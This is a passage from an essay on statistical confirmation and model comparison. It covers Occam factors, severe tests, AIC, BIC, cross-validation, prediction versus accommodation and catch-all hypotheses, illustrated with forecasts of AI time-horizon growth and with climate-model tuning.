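Steele and Werndl treat the general problem in the same way. A hypothesis about the future bears on past data only through assumptions about how the future and the past are connected. If each possible future goes with one particular past, old data can calibrate the forecast. At the other extreme, if any past could equally well have come before any future, all the likelihood ratios are 1, and the old data can't set the forecast's parameters, let alone support its framework.

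Climate scientists disagree about which situation they are in. Stainforth and colleagues wrote in 2007 that "Statements about future climate relate to a never before experienced state of the system", and concluded that no one can calibrate or confirm a model for that state. Knutti and colleagues used past temperatures to constrain their projections to 2100. Steele and Werndl don't take a side, but they note that setting aside some past data for testing wouldn't answer Stainforth's worry. If past data are irrelevant to the forecast, the data held out from fitting are irrelevant too.

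### What flexibility costs

V has nine instances, one for each combination of two yearly rates, so it can match any pair of readings exactly. Its best instance always fits at least as well as the best instance of C, yet readings of 2 and 2 supported C over V. This is because V spreads its probability evenly over the nine possible outcomes, giving each 1/9, while C puts 66% of its probability on the three outcomes in which the readings agree. Readings that agree therefore support C over V, and readings that differ do the reverse.

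Statisticians call this effect Occam's razor, after the medieval principle that explanations should not assume more entities than they need. A separate penalty for the number of parameters is unnecessary, because averaging over the framework's instances already penalises it for those that fit badly. Werndl, in *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, gives the extreme case of a polynomial with 100 free parameters, which fits any 100 data points well. As in Schurz's cases, such data would normally calibrate the framework without confirming it.

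For a framework with one free parameter, there is a simple approximation. In *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014), the framework likelihood is the likelihood of the best-fitting instance multiplied by an "Occam factor":

W = δx/Δx

Here Δx is the width of the range of values the parameter could have had beforehand, and δx is roughly the width of the part that fits the data. Making the range ten times as wide, without adding any values that fit, makes the framework likelihood a tenth as large.

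This can change the conclusion we draw from a real measurement. We can compare two frameworks using the same rise of 3.4 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a scatter of one doubling. In the first, horizons double exactly once a year. This framework has no free parameter, so its likelihood is the 0.15 calculated earlier. In the second, horizons double at some constant rate, and every rate in a given range is equally probable. The best-fitting rate, about 1.7 doublings a year, has a likelihood of 0.40.

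| Range of rates allowed (doublings a year) | Framework likelihood | Compared with exactly one doubling a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 0.23 | favoured by 1.6 to 1 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.13 | disfavoured by 1.1 to 1 |
| 0 to 40 | 0.013 | disfavoured by 11 to 1 |

The best-fitting rate is the same in every row, so a forecaster who only wanted to estimate the rate could ignore the choice of range, but someone comparing the frameworks can't. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a particle-physics paper, likewise warns that the range allowed for a parameter matters much more for comparing models than for estimating the parameter.

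A rate of 40 doublings a year means doubling every nine days, which no one expects. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 40 to seem neutral is in effect saying that rates above 4 are nine times as likely as rates below 4. Allowing every rate up to infinity isn't neutral either. An even spread over an infinite range puts no probability on any finite part of it, and *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) rules out such priors for model comparison.

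Even with the limits agreed, "equally likely" can refer to growth rates or to doubling times, and neither choice is more neutral. Rates of 1 to 3 doublings a year are the same as doubling times of four months to a year. Spreading the probability evenly over those doubling times, instead of over the rates, raises the framework likelihood from 0.23 to 0.26, which is a small change in this case.

More data reduce the problem when the frameworks predict different data. With n independent measurements, the Occam factor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the advantage of a better fit grows exponentially with n. Ten independent measurements averaging the same 3.4 doublings over 713 days would favour even the range of 0 to 40 over exactly one doubling a year, by about 250 to 1. But no number of measurements from the first two years would separate C from S, because both fit those years equally well.

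Worrall's complaint that Bayesians can start from almost any probabilities is more serious for the probabilities of parameter values within a framework than for those of the frameworks themselves. A reader who thinks a forecaster gave exponential growth too high a starting probability can replace that number and multiply by the same likelihood ratio. But the ratio itself depends on how plausible the forecaster considered each parameter value, so a reader who disagrees about those plausibilities has to recalculate it, and can't if the forecaster never stated them.

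Because of this sensitivity, some statisticians have stopped comparing models by the ratio of their framework likelihoods, called the *Bayes factor*. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a physics thesis, still uses the Bayes factor but also measures how much it changes under different priors. For the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayes factor would range from 1.6 to 1 in favour of an adjustable growth rate to 11 to 1 against it, depending on which rates seemed possible beforehand.

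## Judging a fit without prior probabilities: severe tests, information criteria and held-out data

Many statisticians would rather not say how plausible they found each growth rate before they saw the data. Classical statistics lets them avoid this by judging procedures instead of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. A procedure is reliable if it would rarely lead to error when used repeatedly on fresh data. But statisticians disagree about which errors matter most, and so about what a good fit can support.

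A small invented data set makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the time horizon of the best AI system, measured in five successive years, grows from a little over one hour to 16 hours. The base-2 logarithms of the five horizons in hours are 0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.0. Suppose also that the errors in these logarithms follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 0.15.

One forecaster fits a straight line, which means exponential growth, and another fits a quadratic, which can bend. If t is the year, from 1 to 5, the best fits are

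Line: log₂(horizon) = 0.95t − 0.85

Quadratic: log₂(horizon) = 0.036t² + 0.736t − 0.60

The residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared distances between the curve and the data, is 0.075 for the line and 0.057 for the quadratic. The quadratic can't do worse, because its framework includes every straight line as the case where the coefficient of t² is zero. Over the five years the two curves are never more than 0.08 apart. In year ten, the line gives a horizon of about 400 hours and the quadratic about 1,290, 3.2 times as long.

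### Classical tests

A classical hypothesis test starts from the widest framework under consideration, here the quadratic. The tester rejects every instance that makes the data too improbable, usually with a cutoff of 5%. The remaining instances form a 95% confidence interval. If the tester repeated the procedure many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as long as some instance of the widest framework is true.

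For the five horizons, the interval for the coefficient of t² runs from −0.043 to 0.114, which includes zero, so the test does not reject the straight line. If the interval had excluded zero, the same five measurements would have been used both to estimate the bend and as evidence against the line. Classical testers accept this double use of data.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, discuss a 2007 study in which Stone and colleagues tried to explain changes in the Earth's surface temperature between 1940 and 2005 by four influences: greenhouse gases, sulphate emissions, volcanic aerosols and the Sun. The strength of the response to each influence was a free parameter. Leaving out different combinations of influences gave 16 frameworks, all contained in the one with all four. Stone and colleagues fitted the parameters to the temperature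 record and found that the intervals for the first three excluded zero. They concluded that the record favoured the framework with exactly those three over the other 15. Steele and Werndl conclude only that the record rules out the 14 frameworks that lack at least one of the three, because it is also consistent with the Sun having an effect.

The test cannot support or undermine the framework with all four influences, because that framework "is simply assumed true" (Steele and Werndl). The tester is in the same position as the forecaster who gives a framework a probability of 100%.

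This is a serious limit for forecasting, where the rivals are often curves of different kinds. An S-curve isn't a quadratic with one coefficient set to zero, so the test on the five horizons has no bearing on whether growth will level off. To compare the two curves, a classical tester would have to build a wider framework that contains both, and then take that framework for granted.

### Severe tests

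The straight line passed the test, but it might easily have passed even if growth had been speeding up. Mayo's theory of evidence addresses this kind of problem. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she says that a hypothesis passes a *severe* test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

By this standard, the five horizons are poor evidence that growth is exponential. If growth really followed the best-fitting quadratic and the testers repeated all five measurements, then about 46% of the time the estimated bend, in either direction, would be no larger than the one they found. The test is not severe, because it would so often miss acceleration of this size.

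The claim that the coefficient of t² lies between −0.043 and 0.114 does pass with a severity of 0.95. But that interval still allows very different forecasts. If we refit the rest of the curve with the coefficient fixed at each end of the interval, the horizon in year ten is about 100 hours at one end and 17,000 hours at the other.

The tester built this interval from the same data that support it. Mayo sees nothing wrong with that, because the procedure produces a false interval only 5% of the time. She judges a hypothesis by how often the method used to construct it would produce a false one, whether or not that method used the data.

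Mayo (2014) recalls in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* that she used to think hypotheses should come before the data, until a dent in her 1976 Camaro changed her mind. She searched near the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police then had its driver back into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent had led her to the suspect and was also good evidence against him, because another car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

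Other ways of using data twice are much less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study, reported by Kish in 1959, that compared many aspects of how parents had raised their infants, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Some correlations were high, but with so many comparisons, a few were likely to be high by chance. If someone tests 20 independent correlations at the 5% level and none is real, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. Someone who reports only that correlation, as if it were the only one tested, understates the risk of error as 5%.

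#### Hitchcock and Sober's objection

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober doubted that severity could separate the good cases from the bad. In their example, which Mayo quotes, a woman called Marsha measures her desk with a tape. The tape reads 150 centimetres, and she concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres long. She is very unlikely to be off by more than a centimetre, so her conclusion ought to pass a severe test.

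But whether Marsha's measurement passes seems to depend on which hypothesis we mean when we ask how easily it could have fitted. If we mean whatever hypothesis she would have proposed, it was certain to fit, since she would have reported 200 centimetres if the tape had read 200. In that case her measurement fails, and so does every other hypothesis built from data. If we mean the specific claim that the desk is 149 to 151 centimetres long, her measurement passes, because a desk of any other length would probably have given a different reading. But then the correlation found by searching through 20 also passes, because it would have had only a 5% chance of looking significant if it weren't real.

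Mayo replies that the right question, which both readings leave out, is how often the procedure leads to a false conclusion. Marsha's procedure always produces some length but rarely a wrong one, whereas the search through 20 correlations often produces a false correlation. Marsha would indeed have reported 200 centimetres if the desk had been 200 centimetres long, but this is a reason to trust her measurement.

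This answers the objection when we know what the procedure was, but it helps less when we have to work that out. A forecaster who publishes a straight line may have chosen it in advance or tried several curves and kept the straightest, and the two procedures would have different error rates. Mayo concedes that describing the relevant procedure can take some work. Steele and Werndl remain unsure that severity separates the cases as she intends. They also think she is partly addressing a different question from Worrall's, because she isn't asking how much the data favour one framework over another.

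#### Stopping rules, outliers and assumptions

Severity also depends on when people stop collecting data. Suppose someone keeps taking measurements until the 95% interval for an effect excludes zero. If the errors are normally distributed, this will happen eventually, even if there is no effect. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of wrongly finding an effect is already about 14%. A forecaster who refits a trend after every new AI system, and announces a change of pace as soon as the interval excludes the old rate, runs the same risk. The final interval looks the same as one from a single planned test, so readers need to know how many times the forecaster checked.

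People also commonly use the data to explain away a result that doesn't fit their theory. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that cataclysms had struck the ancient world, and when a culture with good records didn't mention them, he said its people had collective amnesia. Mayo objects that this method would have led Velikovsky to diagnose amnesia whether or not anyone had forgotten anything.

She contrasts it with the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. One set of photographic plates from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict the prediction, and astronomers rejected it because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They too used the awkward data to justify rejecting them. But the plates themselves gave evidence of the distortion, which the astronomers probably would not have found if the mirror had been sound. A forecaster who wants to drop an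 outlier should likewise have a reason that a check could have shown to be false.

The eclipse also shows that one test may support only a small part of a theory. The good plates were closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's, but Mayo holds that only the claim about the bending of light passed a severe test. The rest of general relativity could have been wrong in many ways that the plates would not have revealed. Similarly, five years of measurements might severely test the claim that the horizon was growing fast in those years without severely testing the claim that it grows exponentially.

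Mayo's approach lets a tester check assumptions that are taken for granted in a classical test, sometimes with the same data. For example, if errors are independent, points above and below the fitted line shouldn't come in a suspiciously regular order. The five horizons lie above, below, above, below and above the line. Three highs and two lows can come in ten orders, and only this one alternates throughout. Even if all ten were equally likely, this most extreme result would happen 10% of the time. Five points like these can therefore never fail the check at the 5% level, so the independence assumption has survived it without passing a severe test.

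Mayo admits that error rates are often hard to calculate. She once expected statistics to have neat formulas for the effect of using data twice, but found that in many cases it has none.

### The Akaike information criterion

Severity concerns whether a hypothesis is true, but forecasters often want only a curve that predicts well. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, points out that scientists often keep models they know to be false. Such a model can predict better than a more realistic one with more parameters to estimate.

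Extra parameters increase the risk of *overfitting*, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that building a theory to fit known data is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

One such guard is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. When the size of the errors is known, a forecaster can calculate it as

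AIC = RSS/σ² + 2k

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and k is the number of free parameters. A lower score is better.

The penalty of 2k corrects for two effects of fitting noise. Suppose the framework contains the true curve. The forecaster chose the curve in the framework that is closest to the data, so it fits them better than the true curve does. This lowers RSS/σ² by k on average. But the fitted curve differs slightly from the true one, so it fits a new set of measurements worse than the true curve would, again by k on average. RSS/σ² is therefore lower for the old data than for the new data by an average of 2k.

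For the five horizons, AIC slightly favours the line, which scores 0.075/0.0225 + 4 = 7.3, over the quadratic, which scores 0.057/0.0225 + 6 = 8.5. The quadratic's extra parameter reduced RSS/σ² by only 0.8, whereas a useless parameter would have reduced it by 1 on average.

This doesn't mean that the line is probably true. If growth followed the best-fitting quadratic, a line fitted to five measurements like these would still predict better on average than a quadratic fitted to them. The bend would be too small to estimate well, so estimating it would add more error to the predictions than ignoring it.

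AIC uses all the data twice, to fit each curve and to score it. Steele and Werndl interpret the penalty as a correction for this double use. Someone who scored each curve on fresh data would not need the penalty. In this sense, using AIC means accepting the worry behind the rule against double-counting but rejecting the rule.

If the forecaster also had to estimate the size of the errors, the quadratic would have four parameters, and five measurements would be too few for the usual small-sample correction. The correction has a denominator of n − k − 1, where n is the number of measurements and k is the number of parameters, and this would be zero.

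The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's 2k with k times the natural logarithm of n, which is a heavier penalty once there are eight or more data points. It gives 6.6 for the line and 7.4 for the quadratic. Steele and Werndl explain that AIC is meant to find the framework that will predict best, while BIC is meant to find the true one as data accumulate. BIC approximates the framework likelihood, but they doubt that it is really Bayesian. Every straight line is also a quadratic with no bend, so the straight-line framework can never be more probable than the quadratic framework that contains it, whatever their BIC scores.

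In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy reject AIC more broadly. They argue that it is inadequate for many statistical problems on which a Bayesian alternative performs well. The alternative is based on how briefly a message can encode the theory.

#### When a successful prediction adds something

Hitchcock and Sober use overfitting to explain why people trust predictions more than after-the-fact fits. In their example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes a theory.

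If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can calculate the AIC scores of both theories, it makes no difference which data each of them saw. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

If a forecaster publishes the data and the fitting method, readers can check for overfitting themselves, and it matters much less whether the curve came before the data. A record of successful predictions is worth more when the forecaster publishes only a curve. Readers of AI forecasts are often somewhere between these two cases.

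### Cross-validation

A forecaster can also check for overfitting directly by predicting data not used in the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the forecaster removes one point, fits the curve to the others and measures the error in predicting the removed point. The forecaster repeats this for every point and averages the squared errors.

Steele and Werndl stress that cross-validation assesses a procedure, such as "fit a straight line to data of this kind", rather than a particular curve. Each test uses a point left out of the fit, so novelty matters, as Worrall says it should. But every point is used for both fitting and testing, in different rounds, and the forecaster then uses all the points for the final fit. Cross-validation therefore requires use-novel data but still breaks the rule against double-counting. When there is a lot of data, the leave-one-out version and AIC rank models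 in nearly the same way.

They also agree for the five horizons, where the mean squared error is 0.046 for the line and 0.060 for the quadratic. The individual errors explain the difference.

| Year left out | Line's error | Quadratic's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The line does better overall only because of year 3. The quadratic does better in years 2 and 4, and the two are equal in years 1 and 5 because the best quadratic fit to the other four points is a straight line.

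Year 3 has measurements on both sides, so predicting it is *interpolation*, filling a gap between known values. A forecast is *extrapolation* beyond the last known value. A curve can be good at one and bad at the other. Only the last row resembles a forecast, and it doesn't favour either curve.

### Holding out the last points

To test a forecasting method, a forecaster should hold out the most recent data and predict them from the earlier data. The held-out period should be about as long as the period the real forecast covers, because small differences in a curve's shape lead to larger differences in its predictions further ahead. A forecaster with five years of data who wants to predict year ten would therefore have to hold out all five years, which would leave nothing to fit.

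The most we can do here is fit the first three years and predict the last two. The line predicts well, with errors of 0.17 in year 4 and 0.08 in year 5. The quadratic passes exactly through the first three points, then overshoots by 1.0 in year 4 and 2.0 in year 5. It predicts a horizon of 64 hours in year 5, but the measured horizon was 16 hours.

The line's clear win over the quadratic isn't strong evidence that growth is exponential. A quadratic fitted to three points has no data left to average out the noise. With errors of 0.15, it would typically miss the year 5 measurement by about 1.6 even if growth were quadratic, so a miss of 2.0 is not surprising. The test gives a good reason not to extrapolate a quadratic from three points, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the trend bends.

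Steele and Werndl also point out that fitting with half of the data and testing with the rest, as some authors recommend, measures how well the method works with half the data, although the forecaster will eventually use all of it. Holding out that much can still be worthwhile in forecasting, because leave-one-out tests mostly measure the wrong thing. But when a simple trend wins a held-out test, a flexible framework that failed with few data might still do better with more.

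### Will the future resemble the past?

AIC and cross-validation both assume that future data will come from the same process as past data. Steele and Werndl describe the standard version, in which all the data, existing and future, are independent and have the same probability distribution. Horizons that rise every year don't literally satisfy this, so a forecaster has to assume instead that the same curve relating horizon to date, and the same kind of scatter around it, will continue.

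Even then, the scores don't measure how accurate a long forecast will be. AIC's penalty is derived for new measurements from the same five years. The line and the quadratic are almost indistinguishable in those years, so AIC rightly treats the choice between them as unimportant. The choice matters in year ten, when one model's horizon is 3.2 times the other's.

Holding out the last points checks whether the process stayed the same up to the end of the data, but it can't check what happens next. Held-out years can't distinguish between frameworks that agree about every year so far, like C and S in the earlier example. AIC can't either if the frameworks have the same number of parameters.

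According to Steele and Werndl, the philosopher Malcolm Forster thinks a single score also leaves out whether independent measurements of a theory's parameters agree, and he wants them to agree. The wave theory of light does well by this standard, since the two-slit and single-slit experiments give the same wavelength for sodium light. If the wavelengths differed, that would count against the theory, even if it fit each experiment well separately.

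The same check on the five horizons is inconclusive. The estimated growth rate is 0.7 doublings a year over the first two years and 1.2 over the last two, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The gap is too small to show that growth has sped up, but too large to count as close agreement. The quadratic can't be checked this way, because measuring a bend takes at least three points and five points can't be split into two separate sets of three.

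More years of data would make the check stronger. A forecaster could also measure the growth rate on a second, unrelated set of tasks. If the two rates agreed, the trend would be less likely to result from the choice of tasks. But both rates would come from the same past years, so their agreement couldn't rule out a later change that affected both.

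## Frameworks chosen after the data, and rivals nobody has listed

Bayesians may use the same measurements to fit a framework and to judge it, but only if their starting probabilities don't already reflect those measurements. This is hard for a forecaster who considers exponential growth only after seeing that the points on a chart of time horizons lie close to a straight line.

### The detective's mistake

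Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at the scene of a manor host's murder. The detective names a rich lady who was visiting as the most plausible suspect. This judgement already takes the earring and the hair into account, so the detective would be counting the same evidence twice by citing them as a further reason to suspect her.

Two independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds by the product of their likelihood ratios. Treating one piece of evidence E as if it were two therefore multiplies the odds between hypotheses H₁ and H₂ by

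[P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]²

In an earlier example, a forecaster raised the probability of exponential growth from 60% to 82% after seeing data that were three times as probable if growth was exponential. Suppose instead that the forecaster had already seen the chart when choosing 60%, and would otherwise have chosen 33%. The 60% then already reflects the data. Multiplying the odds by three again still gives 82%, but it counts the data twice, as if they favoured exponential growth by nine to one. Both forecasters write down the same calculation, so a reader can't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

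A forecaster can make the same mistake less visibly when assigning probabilities to parameter values. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured a framework with an adjustable growth rate over one with exactly one doubling a year when the allowed range was 1 to 3 doublings a year, but not when it was 0 to 4. A forecaster who narrows the range because the measured rate was 1.7 has used the measurement twice, first to choose the range and then to support the framework.

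### Reconstructing a prior

Steele and Werndl recommend asking how probable each hypothesis would have been if nobody had known the evidence, and then updating once. They recommend this, rather than separate data, as the remedy. A strict Bayesian needs a method like this to learn anything from data they already know, because evidence that is already certain has a probability of 1, and updating on it changes nothing.

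It isn't clear that anyone can reconstruct such a prior. Fuchs and Hartmann (2024), in *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, recount an example from the philosopher John Earman. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and Earman held that explaining this shift was one of Einstein's main aims in developing general relativity. If Mercury had behaved as Newton's theory implied, perhaps nobody would have thought of general relativity or found it plausible enough to pursue, so it is hard to say what its prior probability would have been. Other philosophers think Mercury played no part in how Einstein built the theory, so its role is disputed even though the case is very well documented.

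Exponential growth is an easier case than general relativity, because people had seen it in many other fields before METR measured any time horizons. A forecaster can base a prior on those fields instead of trying to ignore what the chart shows. That won't work for an unusual curve that somebody invented to fit these particular points.

### Curves the reader never sees

Choosing a framework after seeing the data causes a further problem if the forecaster tried several and published only one. Suppose an established framework has a likelihood of 0.15, and a forecaster who wants to improve on it tries eight other curves. One has a likelihood of 0.40 and the other seven have 0.02 each. The forecaster publishes only the best.

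A reader who starts out undecided between the established framework and the published curve will now give the curve a probability of 73%. But if all eight curves were equally plausible beforehand, and *together* were as plausible as the established framework, the published curve started at 1 in 16 and ends up at only 23%. The established framework has 69%, and the seven unpublished curves share the remaining 8%.

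The likelihoods are the same in both calculations. The unpublished curves matter because they show how little prior probability the published one had. The choice of curve was in effect a free parameter with eight possible values, although it doesn't appear in the published formula.

The penalty depends on how plausible each curve was beforehand, as well as on the number of curves. If the winning curve had been as plausible beforehand as the other seven combined, its probability would end up at 56%. So the reader needs to know which curves the forecaster tried and why each seemed worth trying. Even a complete list of fitted curves will leave out those the forecaster dismissed at a glance. Steele and Werndl suspect that climate scientists have similarly discarded many models before comparing the few that looked capable of fitting the record.

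Holding out data doesn't necessarily solve this. If a forecaster picks a type of curve after seeing the whole record, then fits it to the first half and shows that it predicts the second, the second half tests only the parameter values. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) describes a more dishonest version, in which a scientist secretly gathers some evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that she will find it. Most people would say she has exaggerated the support for her theory. That reaction makes sense only if a successful prediction is better evidence than a fit made afterwards.

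### Does prediction beat accommodation?

Philosophers call a fit made after the data are known *accommodation*, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it is weaker evidence than prediction. Scientists disagree too. Schindler surveyed 492 scientists in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, and 54.7% of the natural scientists but only 36.4% of the social scientists said that new phenomena a theory correctly predicts are better evidence than known phenomena it explains.

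The philosopher Patrick Maher defended prediction with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence. An onlooker who has seen the results says that the next toss will be heads. A predictor also says heads, but she wrote down all 100 results in advance and has been right 99 times. Most people would trust the predictor more. Maher argues that this is because she probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. The onlooker can list the same 99 results, but only from having seen them, so the list is no evidence of a method.

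Forecasters have much shorter records, and there are many of them. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Someone who hears only about that person has the same problem as a reader who sees only the best of eight curves.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The onlooker's forecast then seems about as good as the predictor's, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that prediction matters when we can't otherwise tell whether a hypothesis describes a real pattern or just lists unconnected facts. A smooth growth trend is more like the alternating tosses, which suggests that forecasters lose less by accommodating it. But several smooth curves may fit the same points, and we can see that the points form a pattern without knowing which curve will continue.

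Peter Lipton defends prediction by appealing to scientists' motives. A scientist who knows what result a theory must match may force it to match, even if this makes the theory less coherent. For example, some chemists believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. After chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. Scientists can't fudge a theory to match a result they don't yet know.

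Roger White compares the theorist to an archer. If a theorist designed her theory to fit some data, the design explains the fit. Otherwise, the fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he thought this reason provides the extra support, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first. Howson makes a similar point using probabilities. If two frameworks are equally plausible, and one predicts a result outright while the other matches it only after someone sets a free parameter, the fitted version of the second had only part of its framework's prior probability. It therefore usually ends up less probable than the first, regardless of when either was proposed.

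Much of this disagreement is about whether prediction matters in itself. Keynes and Howson deny that it does, and Maher and Lipton don't need to claim otherwise, because they treat a successful prediction as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody had to force to fit the data.

### An advantage for accommodation

Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation can also be a good sign. A scientist who has publicly made a prediction has a motive to alter or invent data to make it appear true. If the data came before the hypothesis, nobody could have faked them to fit it.

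Dellsén calculates the effect with a rule for updating on data D that may be wrong:

P(H) = P(H|D) × P(D) + P(H|not D) × P(not D)

Here P(D) is how confident we now are that the reported data are accurate. Suppose a hypothesis is 80% probable if they are accurate and 30% probable if they aren't. If we are 98% confident in the data because they came before the hypothesis, the hypothesis is 79% probable. If we are only 90% confident because the scientist was hoping for this result, the hypothesis is 75% probable.

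The risk is real. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data. Dellsén also cites an analysis of earlier surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. For Dellsén, the risk includes honest self-deception as well as deliberate fraud.

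Dellsén's argument works best when no hypothesis existed during data collection. In curve fitting, researchers often choose the framework before collecting the data and set only the parameter values afterwards. Someone who already favours exponential growth has a motive to drop a data point that lies far from any exponential curve, even if they haven't settled on a doubling time. The fitted model then accommodates the data, but the data are no safer from this bias than if the model had predicted them.

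### If every curve is public

All these arguments concern people who lack some information. Suppose an evaluator can see every curve a forecaster tried, the measurements, and the reasons for each choice.

Lipton would then think it mattered little whether the forecaster chose the curve before or after seeing the data, because the evaluator could look for fudging directly and might be a better judge of it than the forecaster. Keynes and Howson would say that the timing never mattered, though the full list of curves would help the evaluator assign sensible priors. Maher's argument would lose its force if the evaluator already knew how reliable the forecaster's method was. But when the forecaster chose among the curves partly by judgement, a list of them doesn't show how reliable the method was, so a record of successful predictions would still help.

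White thinks prediction still has some value even for an observer who has all the evidence and background knowledge of the scientific community. How reliably a theorist chooses true theories depends partly on habits of reasoning and on instruments whose reliability nobody fully knows, and successful predictions are evidence about both. Dellsén's worry also remains, because seeing all the curves doesn't show that the measurements are sound. The evaluator would need to check the measurements, including any that the forecaster left out.

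Douglas and Magnus add that making and testing a prediction produces new evidence. Only a new measurement can separate growth curves that match on past data, like C and S in the earlier example, and it does so whether or not anyone predicted its result.

### What would the unlisted frameworks have predicted?

Even a complete list of the curves that people have tried will omit frameworks nobody has thought of. These belong to the catch-all. To find out whether data support a framework M against *everything* else, a forecaster has to divide its likelihood by an average over all its rivals. If N is the only named rival and C is the catch-all, the average is

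P(E|not M) = P(E|N) × P(N|not M) + P(E|C) × P(C|not M)

Suppose a forecaster gives exponential growth a prior probability of 40%, linear growth 40% and the catch-all 20%. A new result has a probability of 30% if growth is exponential and 10% if it is linear, so it favours exponential over linear growth by 3 to 1. Its effect on the probability of exponential growth also depends on how probable the result is under the catch-all, which the forecaster doesn't know.

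| Probability of the result under the catch-all | Exponential growth against everything else | Probability of exponential growth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | favoured by 3.6 to 1 | 71% |
| 30% | favoured by 1.8 to 1 | 55% |
| 90% | disfavoured by 1.2 to 1 | 35% |

The result stops supporting exponential growth once the catch-all gives that result a probability above 70%. A probability that high may seem unlikely, because frameworks that nobody has described would presumably disagree with one another and spread their probability over many results. The catch-all's likelihood also has to include frameworks that clash with the known data, which people don't propose. So even if every framework proposed later fits the data, that doesn't show that the catch-all gives the result a high probability.

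Steele and Werndl find this gap in the climate study that Knutti and colleagues published in 2003. One version of the analysis started by treating every value of the indirect aerosol forcing between −2 and 0 as equally likely. After Knutti and colleagues compared the model with past temperatures, the probability that the forcing lay between −1.2 and 0 rose from 60% to 93%. They also seem to have claimed that the close fit supported the model itself, because the model could easily have failed to match the record. But the fit supports the model only if the record is more probable under the model than under the catch-all, and they didn't estimate how probable the record is under the catch-all. The forcing estimate doesn't need that probability, because it assumes the model is correct.

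Forecasters can avoid the problem by claiming only that one listed framework is more probable than another. Fuchs and Hartmann examine when this is safe. They compare an ideal reasoner, who knows every possible theory, with one whose short list may omit the true theory. Given the same data, the limited reasoner can still reach the same odds between the listed theories as the ideal reasoner if she knows everything those theories predict.

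This condition matters because of how Fuchs and Hartmann assign priors. They make the priors as noncommittal as possible, given what each theory predicts. A theory's prior is then proportional to e^H, where H is the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible observations. Vague theories therefore start with higher priors, but specific theories gain more when their predictions come true. The order in which people thought of the theories has no effect, so on this account old and new data confirm equally well, other things being equal.

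In their example, theory A has an entropy of 0.5 for one quantity and 0.9 for another. Theory B has 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second, so it predicts the second with certainty. The totals are 1.4 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives A a prior of 62%. A reasoner who has overlooked the second quantity misses B's boldest prediction. She compares 0.5 with 0.9, gives A a prior of only 40%, and wrongly ranks B above A.

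Someone who rejects this rule for priors doesn't have to accept the reversal. A correct ranking also doesn't determine how probable the top framework is. If the catch-all has a probability of 80%, the top framework on the list can't have more than 20%.

### When the future may follow different rules

Curves can also mislead when the process that produced the data changes. Steele and Werndl note that people in climate science often expect the same equations to describe the past and the future, but with unrelated parameter values. In that case, we can't learn anything about the future values from past data.

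There are intermediate cases. Suppose that rates of one and two doublings a year were equally plausible beforehand, and that past data favour the faster rate by 9 to 1. Suppose also that there is some chance the future rate will be the same as the past rate, and that otherwise it will be one or two with equal probability, whatever it was before.

| Chance that the old rate carries over | Probability of two doublings a year in future |
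| --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 0% | 50% |

A better fit to the past can't make up for doubt about the first column. With perfect data on the past rate, the middle row would rise only from 70% to 75%. Past changes of pace might help a forecaster estimate the chance of another, but only if their causes stay much the same.

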